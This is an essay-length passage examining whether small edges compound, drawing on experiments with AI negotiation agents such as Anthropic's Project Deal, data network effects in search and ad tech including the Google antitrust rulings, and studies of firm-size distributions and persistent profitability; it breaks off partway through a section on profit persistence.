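In a trial in Canada, Walmart's chatbot negotiated with 89 suppliers and reached a deal with 64 percent of them, against a target of 20 percent (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022, *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*). Walmart saved an average of 1.5 percent and got more time to pay. When Walmart extended the system to other countries, the chatbot reached deals with 68 percent of suppliers and saved 3 percent.

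These figures compare the chatbot with almost no negotiation, so they don't show that it bargains better than a good human buyer. The savings are also limited, because a supplier with a 5 percent profit margin can accept three price cuts of 1.5 percent but would lose money after a fourth.

The shipping company Maersk comes closer to a self-reinforcing advantage. According to MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, its AI negotiation system got better prices after more rounds with the same supplier. A person still approves each final agreement. But what the system learns about one supplier may not help much with another, and it can't push any supplier's prices below cost for long.

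Pactum reports that more than 50 large companies use its negotiation software. One of them, Honeywell, has run over 2,500 negotiations and improved its payment terms by 10 percent. As the vendor, Pactum has an incentive to publicize its successes. Its customers include both Walmart and Ahold Delhaize USA, which compete for the same grocery shoppers. If both save 3 percent, neither gains an advantage over the other, and their suppliers bear the cost.

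Suppliers may also object. A case study from the Thunderbird School of Global Management reports savings at Walmart and Maersk but also difficulty maintaining relationships with suppliers. A supplier with other customers can stop dealing with a buyer that uses software to get better terms from it every year.

### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic had AI agents trade belongings on behalf of 69 employees from its San Francisco office, who had volunteered and each had a budget of $100 (*Project Deal*, 2026). The volunteers told Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how it should bargain. Claude agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, the office chat system, without consulting the volunteers again, and one agent bought a volunteer a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

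Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the versions differed. After they completed a survey, Anthropic revealed that one of the all-Opus versions was real, and people exchanged the goods. The 186 deals in that version were worth just over $4,000. The deals in the mixed versions were simulated, so nobody lost money by being represented by Haiku.

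This is a strong design because the experiment assigned models to people at random, and the same people offered the same things every time. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
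| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so Opus's advantage was worth about 13 percent of the price to sellers and about 12 percent to buyers. Both are much larger than the 2 percent edge from the 51 percent coin. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. But the estimates include only completed sales, so if Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the gain came from that rather than from haggling.

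Participants' instructions made less difference than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which was not significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell.

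People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had favored Opus, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference.

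Such a loss is hard to see because someone who pays $20 for a lamp never finds out that a better agent would have got it for $17.55. A company could find out by giving both models the same negotiations. Anthropic detected an average difference of $3.64 with only 44 items, each sold by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. Consumers are therefore more likely than large firms to keep a bad negotiator for years.

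### Better models or better instructions

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also knew its own budget, and the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. To measure the loss from using a weaker agent, they looked at 39 negotiations completed by every pairing they compared, with deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, as the baseline. Weaker sellers got 9.5 percent less on average, and weaker buyers paid about 2 percent more.

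The 9.5 percent is a share of the sale price, so the seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. If a seller's costs are 80 percent of the normal price, a 9.5 percent lower price cuts the profit almost in half. But the average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive properties probably account for much of the result. The weak models, such as GPT-3.5, were also old when the study came out.

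OpenAI's o3 got the best prices, but its hard bargaining meant it closed fewer deals than most of the other models. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and their average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller than that of agents with tight budgets. This is the opposite of the wealth-attained advantage in the yard-sale model, although a rich user could presumably avoid this by telling the agent a lower budget.

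A stronger model doesn't always gain more than a weaker one when the two negotiate. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got slightly more. When models from different companies negotiated, capability predicted poorly which would get more. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent of the gains from trade when it sold to its rivals, while Google's kept 48 percent.

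How patient each agent was instructed to be had the largest effect on how the two sides divided the gains. A more patient agent can hold out for a better price. Anyone can change this instruction for free, so it is unlikely to give anybody a lasting advantage. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19 percent of negotiations, while the stronger models almost never did. A simple program that checks the profit before the agent signs would prevent most of these losses.

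*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) found that people's instructions to their agents mattered a great deal. Participants wrote a strategy for an agent to negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so any price in between left both better off. Participants earned more if their agents did well, and they could test their instructions as often as they liked.

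When AI agents negotiated for people, the results were at least as unequal as when people negotiated for themselves. In a presentation of the work, Imas and colleagues report that the wording of the instructions explained 63 percent of the variation, and the personal characteristics of the people who wrote them about 17 percent. Better models made little difference. The researchers call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

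This result may be compatible with Project Deal's because the two experiments tested different things. Anthropic's volunteers had a short chat, and the analysis measured only whether they wanted aggressive bargaining. Imas's participants wrote a complete plan for one kind of negotiation, with limits they knew in advance. A good plan probably helps more in that setting than in an open market, where the agent must also find someone to trade with.

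Later evidence is also mixed. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees' agents traded books, and the company then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again mattered more than the instructions. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition with over 180,000 negotiations, in which entrants wrote the agents' instructions. Friendly agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. If instructions do give a large advantage, a rival can copy it by obtaining a page of text.

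### Good agents for the rich or cheap agents for all

*Agentic Inequality* (2026), by Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, argues that AI agents could widen the gap between rich and poor in ways that earlier technology did not. Agents can bargain directly against each other, so someone with a worse agent could lose money to someone with a better one, which doesn't usually happen with slow and fast computers. People may differ in whether they can get an agent, how good it is and how many they can run.

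More agents can search more widely, but the benefit of adding each one shrinks quickly. Suppose sellers' prices for a lamp are spread evenly between $15 and $25, each agent gets one quote, and the buyer takes the lowest. A buyer with one agent pays $20 on average. A buyer with nine pays $16, and a buyer with 99 pays $15.10, only 90 cents less. Copies of the same model may also search in the same places, and returns can fall sharply when agents are too alike (Sharp et al.).

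They also make the case for the opposite outcome. If falling model prices make good agents cheap, ordinary people could use them to compare offers, spot deceptive prices and challenge bills that they now just pay. Rich people and companies already have lawyers and purchasing departments, so a competent agent would help them less. Even if the best agents stay expensive, a cheaper one may be good enough for most purposes.

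In *PieArena* (2026), leading language models negotiated about as well as business school students. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that language models and people gained similar amounts in a trading game, but software built for the game gained more than either. A firm that can afford specialized software might therefore keep an edge over people who use chatbots.

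Haiku users did worse than Opus users in Project Deal, but they may still have done better than they would have without an agent, since many of them would probably never have got round to selling their old things. Nobody in Project Deal bargained for themselves, so its results can't show whether people with weaker agents did better than they would have on their own.

Cheap agents also have to be reliable. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports on a Visa test in which shopping agents failed nearly half the time. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes 6,156 simulated shopping trips by nine models, of which only Claude Opus never fell for the fake offer. For most shoppers, avoiding such mistakes may be worth more than skillful haggling.

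American law also gives websites wide freedom to keep agents out, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*. A court issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity, and the emerging standard is that an agent needs permission from the website as well as from its user. Under that standard, a shop could use the best available agent to set its prices while requiring its customers to shop without one.

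AI developers might themselves limit the advantage their agents give. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side. But a developer whose agents negotiate less aggressively risks losing customers to its competitors.

### What $5 an item would need to compound

Suppose two agents using Haiku would agree on $20 for a used lamp. By Project Deal's estimates, a buyer using Opus would pay $17.55, and a seller using Opus would get $22.68. A dealer who used Opus and traded only with people using Haiku would make $5.13 on each lamp she bought and resold, or 29 percent of what she paid.

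If she trades one lamp a week and spends the profit, she makes $267 a year, which is an additive payoff. If she instead starts with $100 and puts all her money into more lamps each week, she has about $1,300 after ten weeks and, in theory, $62 million after a year.

She would run out of lamps long before that. By week 15 she would have about $4,700, which is more than all the goods in the real Project Deal market sold for. She could expand to other offices and other goods, but each new market would also need people with weaker agents. If collecting and delivering each lamp costs her $5 in time and fuel, she is left with 13 cents per lamp.

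Her profit also depends on her customers keeping Haiku. If the people she buys from switch to Opus, her buying price rises to $20.23. If the people she sells to switch as well, her selling price falls to $20.23, and she makes no profit. Customers could also sell directly to each other, or to a second dealer with Opus who offers them a better price.

The bargaining studies barely tested whether gains compound, since none let the winners reinvest them. People in Project Deal made about three sales and three purchases per market, and nobody was trying to run a business. Zhu and colleagues, and Liang and Xu, ran far more negotiations, but each negotiation started afresh. Their results show that an edge can recur in many separate deals, which is necessary for compounding but not enough.

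People who got a bad deal also could not switch to a better model, because the researchers chose the models. Agents could turn down an offer, but their owners could not leave for another market. The survey in Project Deal suggests that some people might not try to switch or leave, because those with Haiku seemed about as satisfied as those with the stronger model. This evidence is indirect and comes from a single week in which no one had advertised a better agent to the participants.

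In *Diagon* (2026), an experiment where AI agents could do tasks themselves or pay other agents to do them, wealth ended up more equal when the agents could trade. The Gini coefficient was 0.33 with the market and 0.42 without it. Trade also made each completed task more valuable relative to its cost, a gain that the yard-sale model leaves out. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether better negotiators become richer than others.

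## Do platforms turn small data advantages into lasting dominance?

A lamp dealer with a better AI agent soon runs out of people to trade with. A search engine, online marketplace or ride-hailing app can partly escape this limit, because each new user may make the service more attractive to the next. Such platforms also make millions of decisions a day about prices and rankings, so an edge worth a few cents per decision can earn them a lot of money.

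### Network effects and data

A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as more people join. If ten people own telephones, each can call nine others, and if a hundred do, each can call ninety-nine. The effect can also run between two groups. Shoppers visit a marketplace because it has many sellers, and sellers list their goods there because of the shoppers.

In a data feedback loop, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. A driver whose map steers her around a traffic jam benefits from data sent by the phones of drivers ahead, but the same information from road sensors would help her just as much. A rival can therefore weaken the loop by finding other data, but a rival social network has no substitute for a user's friends.

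The loop also tends to weaken as data accumulates. Suppose an app estimates restaurant quality by averaging diners' ratings, and a single rating is typically off by one star. The average is typically off by 0.2 stars with 25 independent ratings, 0.1 with 100, and 0.01 with 10,000. Hardly anyone needs an estimate more accurate than 0.1 stars to choose a restaurant, so an app with 100 ratings per restaurant can compete with one that has 10,000.

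### When data protects a leader

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two firms that compete for the same customers in every period. A customer who buys from a firm gets this value:

s + f(N)

Here s is what the product is worth without any data, N is the number of customers the firm has already learned from, and f is the value of what it has learned. The firms also set prices, and either may sell below cost to win customers whose data will help it later.

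If two firms have identical products and learning curves, the one with more data wins every period, and each win makes the next one easier. If their learning curves differ, the outcome depends on the total value each firm could create from learning if it won every period from now on, with later gains discounted. An entrant with little data can therefore win if it has more left to learn.

For example, suppose data adds $3 a month to the value of an established navigation app, and more data would add nothing. A newcomer's better algorithm would add $4 a month, but only after two years of serving the market. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to $4/1.1², or $3.31, a month starting immediately. Because this is more than the leader's $3, the newcomer can undercut the leader until it catches up. If learning took four years, the equivalent would be $2.73 a month, and the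 leader would keep the market.

In this model, the newcomer can always pay for its early losses, and everyone knows in advance how well it will learn. A real newcomer has to convince investors that it will learn well enough, and may run out of money before it does.

How well data protects a leader also depends on whether it improves the product for the user who supplied it or for everyone. A smart thermostat learns when one household likes to be warm, which makes that household reluctant to switch but does little to attract others. Traffic data from one driver helps all the others. Hagiu and Wright find that a leader is best protected when its product learns in both ways, because users then want to stay where they have a history and where they expect other people to go. They think Google probably benefits from this in search, even though users can switch to Microsoft's search engine, Bing,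 at no cost.

Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, apply the model to particular products. Nest, the first maker of smart thermostats, now has strong competitors, probably because a thermostat needs only a little data to learn a household's habits. For driver-assistance systems such as Mobileye's, by contrast, getting from 90 to 99.99 percent accuracy takes far more driving data than reaching 90 percent did, but the last few points are worth the most because lives depend on them. Data also gives little protection if rivals can see the resulting improvement and copy it, as they can with the layout of an app.

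A small data advantage can matter more under competition than for a firm on its own. *Competing Bandits* (2020) models firms that must experiment to find out what works. Experiments make a product slightly worse for a while, and if users leave during that time, the firm loses the data they would have provided. In some versions of the model, a small gap in performance grows until one firm has almost no users. How far the gap grows in practice depends on how quickly users notice it and leave.

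### How much extra data is worth

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, used Amazon's own records to test whether more data improved its sales forecasts. Forecasts improved as a product's sales history got longer, but adding more products made almost no difference. In theory, both should help, with errors shrinking in proportion to the square root of the amount of data.

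Amazon's forecasts therefore improved less from selling many products than from selling each one for a long time. Sales data on millions of other products hardly helps to predict sales of a particular teapot, so a smaller shop that has sold the teapot for as long may forecast almost as well. Each extra week of history should also help less than the last. At the theoretical rate, a shop that goes from 25 weeks of history to 100 halves the part of its error that depends on the length of that history, and then needs 300 more weeks to halve it again.

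Search engines should be a better case for the feedback loop, because people keep typing searches nobody has typed before. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) followed 43,991 search terms new to Bing and measured how often people clicked on the top result as searches accumulated. Results improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of searches, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 searches helped about as much as going from 100 to 200. The paper estimates that Google's data would raise the share of Bing searches that led to a click on the top result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent.

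Such a small improvement matters only if it brings in users who improve the product again. Suppose a search engine gains 10 percentage points of market share for some outside reason, and the extra data then attracts more users. If each round brings in half as many people as the one before, the total gain is 20 points. If each round brings in 1 percent as many, it is 10.1 points. Growth sustains itself only if each round brings in at least as many people as the last. In their model of search, Allcott and colleagues estimate that data feedback adds only about 1 percent to a change in market share, so the advantage hardly compounds.

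They call this part of their work speculative. It relies on strong assumptions, covers only new search terms and leaves out other benefits of size, such as spreading the cost of indexing the web over more searches.

### Why people stay with Google

If click data explains so little, Google's market share must have other causes. Allcott and colleagues looked for them in a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users, whose searches they recorded through a browser extension. At the start, 96 percent mainly used Google.

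Researchers asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2 percent of the Google users picked Bing, so the effort of changing a setting did not keep the rest on Google. The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. At $10, 58 percent of Google users agreed, and a third of those who switched stayed with Bing once they could choose freely. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

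A third group was offered $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back afterward. Two months later, Bing still had a 46 percent share among those who accepted. Of the people who kept using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of the results on each page. These participants noticed and gave Bing lower ratings, but its share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The true effect could be as large as 9 points. If it is close to 3.4, a rival that used more data to improve its results would win few users.

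The researchers then used the results to simulate what would happen to Google's share of US desktop searches, counting only Google and Bing.

| Simulated change | Google's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Bing gets Google's search and click data | 88.9% |
| Chrome users must choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone pays attention and judges quality correctly | 75.8% |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.1% |
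| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.1% |

About three quarters of users would therefore choose Google even if they knew both products well. Another 13% use it out of habit or because they don't know the alternative. Changing the default setting can get far more people than that to switch, including many who prefer Google, while sharing data gets almost nobody to switch.

The participants were better educated and richer than the average American. The experiment did not cover mobile phones, where changing a default may be harder. It also cannot show how Google's product became so good. Years of extra data may have helped, even if more data would add little now.

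### Small gains on millions of transactions

Court documents and outside research describe three systems that may have given a platform a small gain on each of a great many transactions.

Google used data on past bids to compete for advertising space. When someone opens a news site, software called an ad server offers the empty space for sale, and an ad exchange auctions it in a fraction of a second. Google ran a leading ad server and a leading exchange, and it also bid for advertisers through Google Ads. In a court filing described in Fox Business' *Google’s secret ‘Project Bernanke’ revealed in Texas antitrust case*, Google said Project Bernanke used data on past bids through Google Ads to adjust its clients' bids and win auctions that rival tools would otherwise have won.

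Suppose two of Google's clients bid $10 and $8 for a thousand ad views, and the best bid from anyone else is $5. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, the publisher should get $8 before fees. According to AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue*, which draws on a complaint by Texas and other states, Google used a higher bid to set what advertisers paid than to set what publishers received. In this example, it could charge $8, pay $5, and either keep the other $3 or use it to raise a client's bid in a later auction.

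A 2013 internal presentation, which Google accepted as genuine, included a forecast that the project would bring in $230 million that year, about 0.4 percent of Google's revenue. This is very strong evidence that the project existed, but the account of how it worked comes from Google's opponents. Texas compared the project to insider trading. Google replied that other buying tools had comparable information, according to Engadget's *Google allegedly gave its ad system an advantage with a special project*.

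If the states are right, this case comes closest of the three to a compounding advantage, because money from one auction helped Google win the next. Each extra win also took business from a rival and gave Google more data on bids. A competitor with equally good mathematicians could not have copied the method without handling as many of the bids.

In its 2023 complaint against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company used a pricing system called Nessie to predict which products other online shops would make more expensive if Amazon did so first. According to the FTC, Amazon raised those prices and kept them high if the others followed, which earned it more than $1 billion in extra profit. The FTC also says that in April 2018 alone, Nessie set the prices of more than eight million items that customers bought for a total of nearly $194 million. Amazon says that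 the FTC mischaracterizes the tool, that it was meant to stop price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that the company stopped using it years ago.

Even if every allegation is true, Nessie would be a poor way for Amazon to outgrow other shops. It worked only when those shops raised their prices too, so they also earned more on each sale, and customers paid more at both. Amazon would have gained on its rivals only to the extent that it sold more of the affected products or made better use of the extra money.

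In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied about 1.5 million trips by 258 British Uber drivers, using data the drivers had obtained from the company. In 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", in which an algorithm varies fares and drivers' pay separately. Afterwards, Uber's typical share of the fare rose from about 25 to 29 percent, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers' average hourly earnings before costs, adjusted for inflation, fell from over £22 to just over £19.

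On a £20 trip, 4 percentage points is 80 pence. The trip records are detailed, but the drivers volunteered and may not be typical. The study compares their pay before and after the change, so more drivers or fewer passengers could explain part of the fall in hourly pay, though they are less likely to explain why Uber kept more of each fare. Uber disputed the figures.

The money Uber gained came from its drivers and passengers, so the case resembles the builder whose discount may come from skill or from suppliers who have no other buyers. An algorithm can find the lowest pay a driver will accept, but that minimum depends on what other apps offer.

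### How Google kept its rivals small

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He found that more users gave Google more data, which improved its results and its advertising. Google then used some of its advertising revenue to pay Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default search engine, which brought in more users. According to the ruling, Google received about nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and about half of all American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts.

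Allcott and colleagues cite the ruling's figure of about $26 billion a year for Google's spending on these defaults. They also cite its account of Google's own experiments, which suggested that the company could make its search results significantly worse without losing much revenue. A firm facing close competition on quality would lose a lot of revenue if it did that.

The court gave data a larger role than Allcott and colleagues do. It considered mobile phones and very rare searches, where Google's data lead was greatest, while their simulation measured how additional click data would affect Bing on desktop computers. Both accounts fit a market in which data once helped Google pull ahead and defaults now do more to keep it ahead. Judge Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine, but ruled its contracts illegal because of how they shut out rivals.

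The findings in the advertising case attribute less of Google's dominance to data and skill. *In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* (Castel, 2025) summarizes these findings, which another federal judge, Leonie Brinkema, made in April 2025. Google's ad server, which it acquired by buying DoubleClick for $3.1 billion in 2008, had at least 91 percent of the world market from 2018 to 2022. Google illegally tied the server to its ad exchange, AdX, by requiring websites that wanted real-time bids from AdX to use the server too (Simpson Thacher, *District Court Rules Google Is a Monopolist in Ad Tech*, 2025).

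Other rules gave AdX an advantage in the auctions themselves. Under "First Look", AdX could buy a space as soon as its bid beat a minimum price, before other exchanges could make a live bid. With a $2 minimum, AdX could win at $2.01 even if an advertiser on another exchange would have paid $3. Under "Last Look", AdX could see its rivals' bids in an auction that was otherwise sealed. If the highest rival bid was $3, AdX could win with $3.01.

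Seeing the other bids gave AdX a kind of decision advantage, since it could judge how much to offer better than anyone else. It did not need better forecasts to do this because Google owned the ad server, and any exchange in the same position could have won by a cent.

Google's size then made it hard for rivals to catch up. Its ad exchange, AdX, had 54 to 65 percent of the market, while the next largest had 6 percent, according to TechSpot's *Google claims partial victory*. For more than a decade Google took 20 percent of each sale on AdX, even as other exchanges cut their fees. Meta had plenty of engineers and data but gave up on building an ad server because it could not reach the necessary scale, according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025).

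Brinkema rejected the claim that Google had a monopoly in the networks that serve advertisers, because she found that these networks were not a separate market. Castel's list of the conduct that supported the monopoly finding does not include Project Bernanke, the cleverest use of data among these practices.

Better decisions therefore explain much of Google's success in search, where most people would choose it even if it weren't the default. Control of defaults added to that lead by keeping users from trying the alternatives. In advertising technology, Google's success came mostly from control of access. Even with equally good algorithms, rivals could have lost auctions in which Google saw their bids.

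### Leaders that lost

Myspace was the largest social network in the United States when Facebook overtook it. News Corporation had bought Myspace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold Myspace for about $35 million in 2011. People can move to a new social network one group at a time. Facebook began with students at a single university, who cared mostly about reaching each other, and then spread to other universities. Once people start to leave the older network, the network effect works in reverse, since each person who leaves gives their friends less reason to stay.

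Microsoft's Internet Explorer accounted for over 90 percent of web browsing in the early 2000s and came installed on almost every new computer. It lost its dominance as users moved to Firefox and then to Google's Chrome, which is evidence that being the default cannot alone protect a leader indefinitely. Chrome was faster, but Google could also advertise it on the most visited page on the internet, so control of access to users helped the challenger as well.

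A new technology can also make old data much less valuable. Speech-recognition programs such as Nuance's Dragon used to improve as they adapted to one person's voice, which gave that person a reason to stay. Researchers then used large collections of speech to train systems that worked for almost anyone from the first sentence. Hagiu and Wright point out that this allowed many companies to offer speech recognition without years of data on each user.

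These cases show that dominant platforms can fall, but not how often. Famous failures are easy to remember, and Google has led in search for more than twenty years.

### What chatbots have done to search

ChatGPT is the most serious challenge to Google's position in that time. OpenAI built it without Google's search records, mostly from public text, and by October 2025 it had about 800 million users a week. People could now ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. In May 2025 Eddy Cue, a senior Apple executive, testified that searches in Apple's browser had fallen the previous month for the first time, and he attributed the drop to AI.

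Google replied that its total number of searches was still growing. Its search revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about 17 percent higher than a year earlier, according to results its parent company published in February 2026. So chatbots had taken over some of what people used search engines for without yet shrinking Google's business, perhaps partly because Google put AI answers at the top of its own results, where its existing users would see them without changing anything.

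Judge Brinkema expected AI, together with Google's data and scale, to further benefit Google's advertising business as well, according to a passage that the Justice Department quoted in its slides for the court. Google argued in the same case that AI was already changing competition in advertising technology. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but both claims can be true if AI brings in new competitors and also makes Google's data more useful.

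AI may also weaken some ordinary network effects. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a newcomer with enough computing power can reproduce some of what an established platform built over years, such as listings and content. A new travel site, for example, could generate descriptions of every hotel in Portugal within a day, but not honest reviews by people who had stayed there. The paper predicts that advantages based on verified information will last longer.

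Chatbots also have data feedback loops. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI may use people's conversations to improve its models, but considers such effects minor compared with the savings from producing AI on a large scale. Since then, chatbots have begun to remember users' projects and preferences. Like the thermostat, they learn about a single user, which makes switching less attractive. But a user who wants to leave can ask the old chatbot to write down what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one.

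## Do better-run firms keep pulling ahead of the rest?

Records of thousands of ordinary firms are a fairer test than Google and Amazon of whether a decision advantage compounds. People study Google and Amazon because they became so large, but the broader records include firms that started well and then stalled.

### How chance produces giant firms

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, also known as the law of proportionate growth, a bakery with ten employees and a car maker with 100,000 have the same chance of growing by 5 percent next year. If S₀ is a firm's starting size and g₁, g₂ and so on are its yearly growth rates, its size after t years is

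Sₜ = S₀ × (1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₜ)

Taking logarithms, as in the derivation of the Kelly criterion, gives a sum:

ln Sₜ = ln S₀ + ln(1 + g₁) + ln(1 + g₂) + … + ln(1 + gₜ)

A sum of many independent random terms tends toward a bell curve. The logarithm of firm size is such a sum, so it follows a bell curve, with most firms small and a few enormous. The curve also gets wider every year.

Suppose 100,000 firms start at the same size and each tosses a fair coin every year, growing by 25 percent on heads and shrinking by 20 percent on tails. One good year and one bad year cancel out, so the typical firm stays about the same size. Yet the largest 1 percent account for about 5 percent of all sales after 10 years, 21 percent after 50 years and 45 percent after 100. As in the yard-sale model, sizes become very unequal even though no firm makes better decisions than any other.

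In this version the inequality grows forever. Entry and exit can stabilize it. Suppose each firm has a one-third chance of doubling and a two-thirds chance of halving, so that its average size stays constant. A one-person firm that would have halved closes instead, and a new one-person firm replaces it. The number of firms of each size settles down once as many move up from a size class as move down into it from the class above:

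N(k) × 1/3 = N(k + 1) × 2/3

Here N(k) is the number of firms in class k, and firms in each class are twice as large as those in the class below. Each class therefore has half as many firms as the one below it, and the number of firms above a given size is inversely proportional to that size, which is Zipf's law.

In *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, Axtell (2001) found almost exactly this pattern among the 4.8 million American firms that had employees in 1997. The table below shows totals from his counts, with each prediction calculated from the actual number in the row above.

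| Employees | Number of firms | Zipf's law predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 122 or more | 75,824 | – |
| 1,094 or more | 7,408 | 8,456 |
| 9,842 or more | 842 | 823 |
| 88,574 or more | 54 | 94 |

There were fewer giant firms than the law predicts, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the largest firms had been pulling away from all the others.

A good fit doesn't prove that luck made these firms large, since other processes can produce the same pattern. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), Axtell himself points out that the standard random-growth models make firms fluctuate in ways that real ones don't. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (Denrell, Fang and Liu, 2015) notes that real growth differs from the simple coin-toss model in that very good and very bad years are far more common than a bell curve would predict, and large firms' growth varies less than small firms'.

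*Gibrat's Law*, by Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik, reports mixed results from tests of the law. Still, average growth seems to depend little on firm size, which is some evidence against the idea that advantages usually compound. If most large firms had grown through an advantage that was still compounding, they would on average still be outgrowing small firms.

### Long winning streaks

*Random Walks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (Denrell, 2004) shows that ten-year streaks of beating rivals are likely even among firms that start out identical and differ only in luck, so a firm with such a streak may not be better run.

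Suppose two delivery companies start with the same costs. Each year, luck permanently lowers one company's costs a little relative to the other's, perhaps because a new road opens next to its depot. Over ten years, there is about a 35 percent chance that the same company is cheaper to run every year and only a 6 percent chance that each is cheaper in five, although most people would expect the lead to switch back and forth. If each year's change lasted only one year, those chances would be 0.2 percent and 25 percent.

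The leader in this example has lower costs, and its owners get richer. But it doesn't make better decisions than its rival, so the rival is just as likely to have better luck next year.

Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, estimated how many American companies did better between 1965 and 2008 than this kind of luck would allow. They ranked companies by performance each year and measured how often companies moved between ranks. They used those frequencies to calculate how many long runs near the top would occur by chance, then compared that with the actual number.

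*Charting superior business performance* (Raynor and Ahmed, 2015) reports how companies' rankings by return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of what a company owns, change from year to year. A company in the top tenth has a 52 percent chance of staying there the next year and a 17 percent chance of dropping into the bottom half. If a company's chance of staying in the top tenth depended only on its current rank, about 3 in every 1,000 top-tenth companies would stay there for the next nine years.

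Henderson and colleagues found more long-term winners than luck would produce, but also enough lucky ones to mislead many observers. Managerial Econ's *Lucky or Good?* (2010) describes an early draft of the study that looked closely at 865 firms. Of these, 45 reached the top tenth at least five times, compared with about 37 expected from luck alone. Some of the 45 were probably excellent companies, but someone who picked one to learn from would usually have picked a lucky one.

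In Deloitte's *You should be so lucky*, Raynor reports that fewer than 350 of more than 25,000 companies (about 1.4 percent) had records distinguishable from luck. A company needed at least ten years in the top tenth to qualify. In *Sustained competitive advantage*, Wiggins and Ruefli (2002) used a different method to study 6,772 firms over 25 years. They also concluded that very few firms did much better than their rivals, and that those firms very rarely kept their lead.

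These tests set a high bar for detecting skill. A real company that has a good year is more likely to have another, and the simulation copies those odds, so some of what the tests count as luck may be an edge that lasted three or four years. A builder that pays 1 percent less for materials than others might also never get near the top tenth, and the tests would then miss its advantage.

### How fast high profits fall

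Fama and French (2000), in *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings*, estimated how quickly American companies' profitability returns to its expected level. On average, the gap closes by about 38 percent a year. A company 10 percentage points above its expected level would be 6.2 points above it after one year, 3.8 after two and less than 1 after five.

In their model, each company has its own expected level of profitability, which depends on its dividends and on how investors value it. The 38 percent figure therefore describes how quickly unusual results fade toward that level, and doesn't imply that all companies end up equally profitable. Very high profits fall faster than slightly high ones, and low profits recover faster than high profits fall.

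The economist Dennis Mueller began a line of research on what remains after the unusual part has faded. These studies typically estimate two numbers for each firm, a and λ, from a rule like this:

profit above average this year = a + λ × (profit above average last year)

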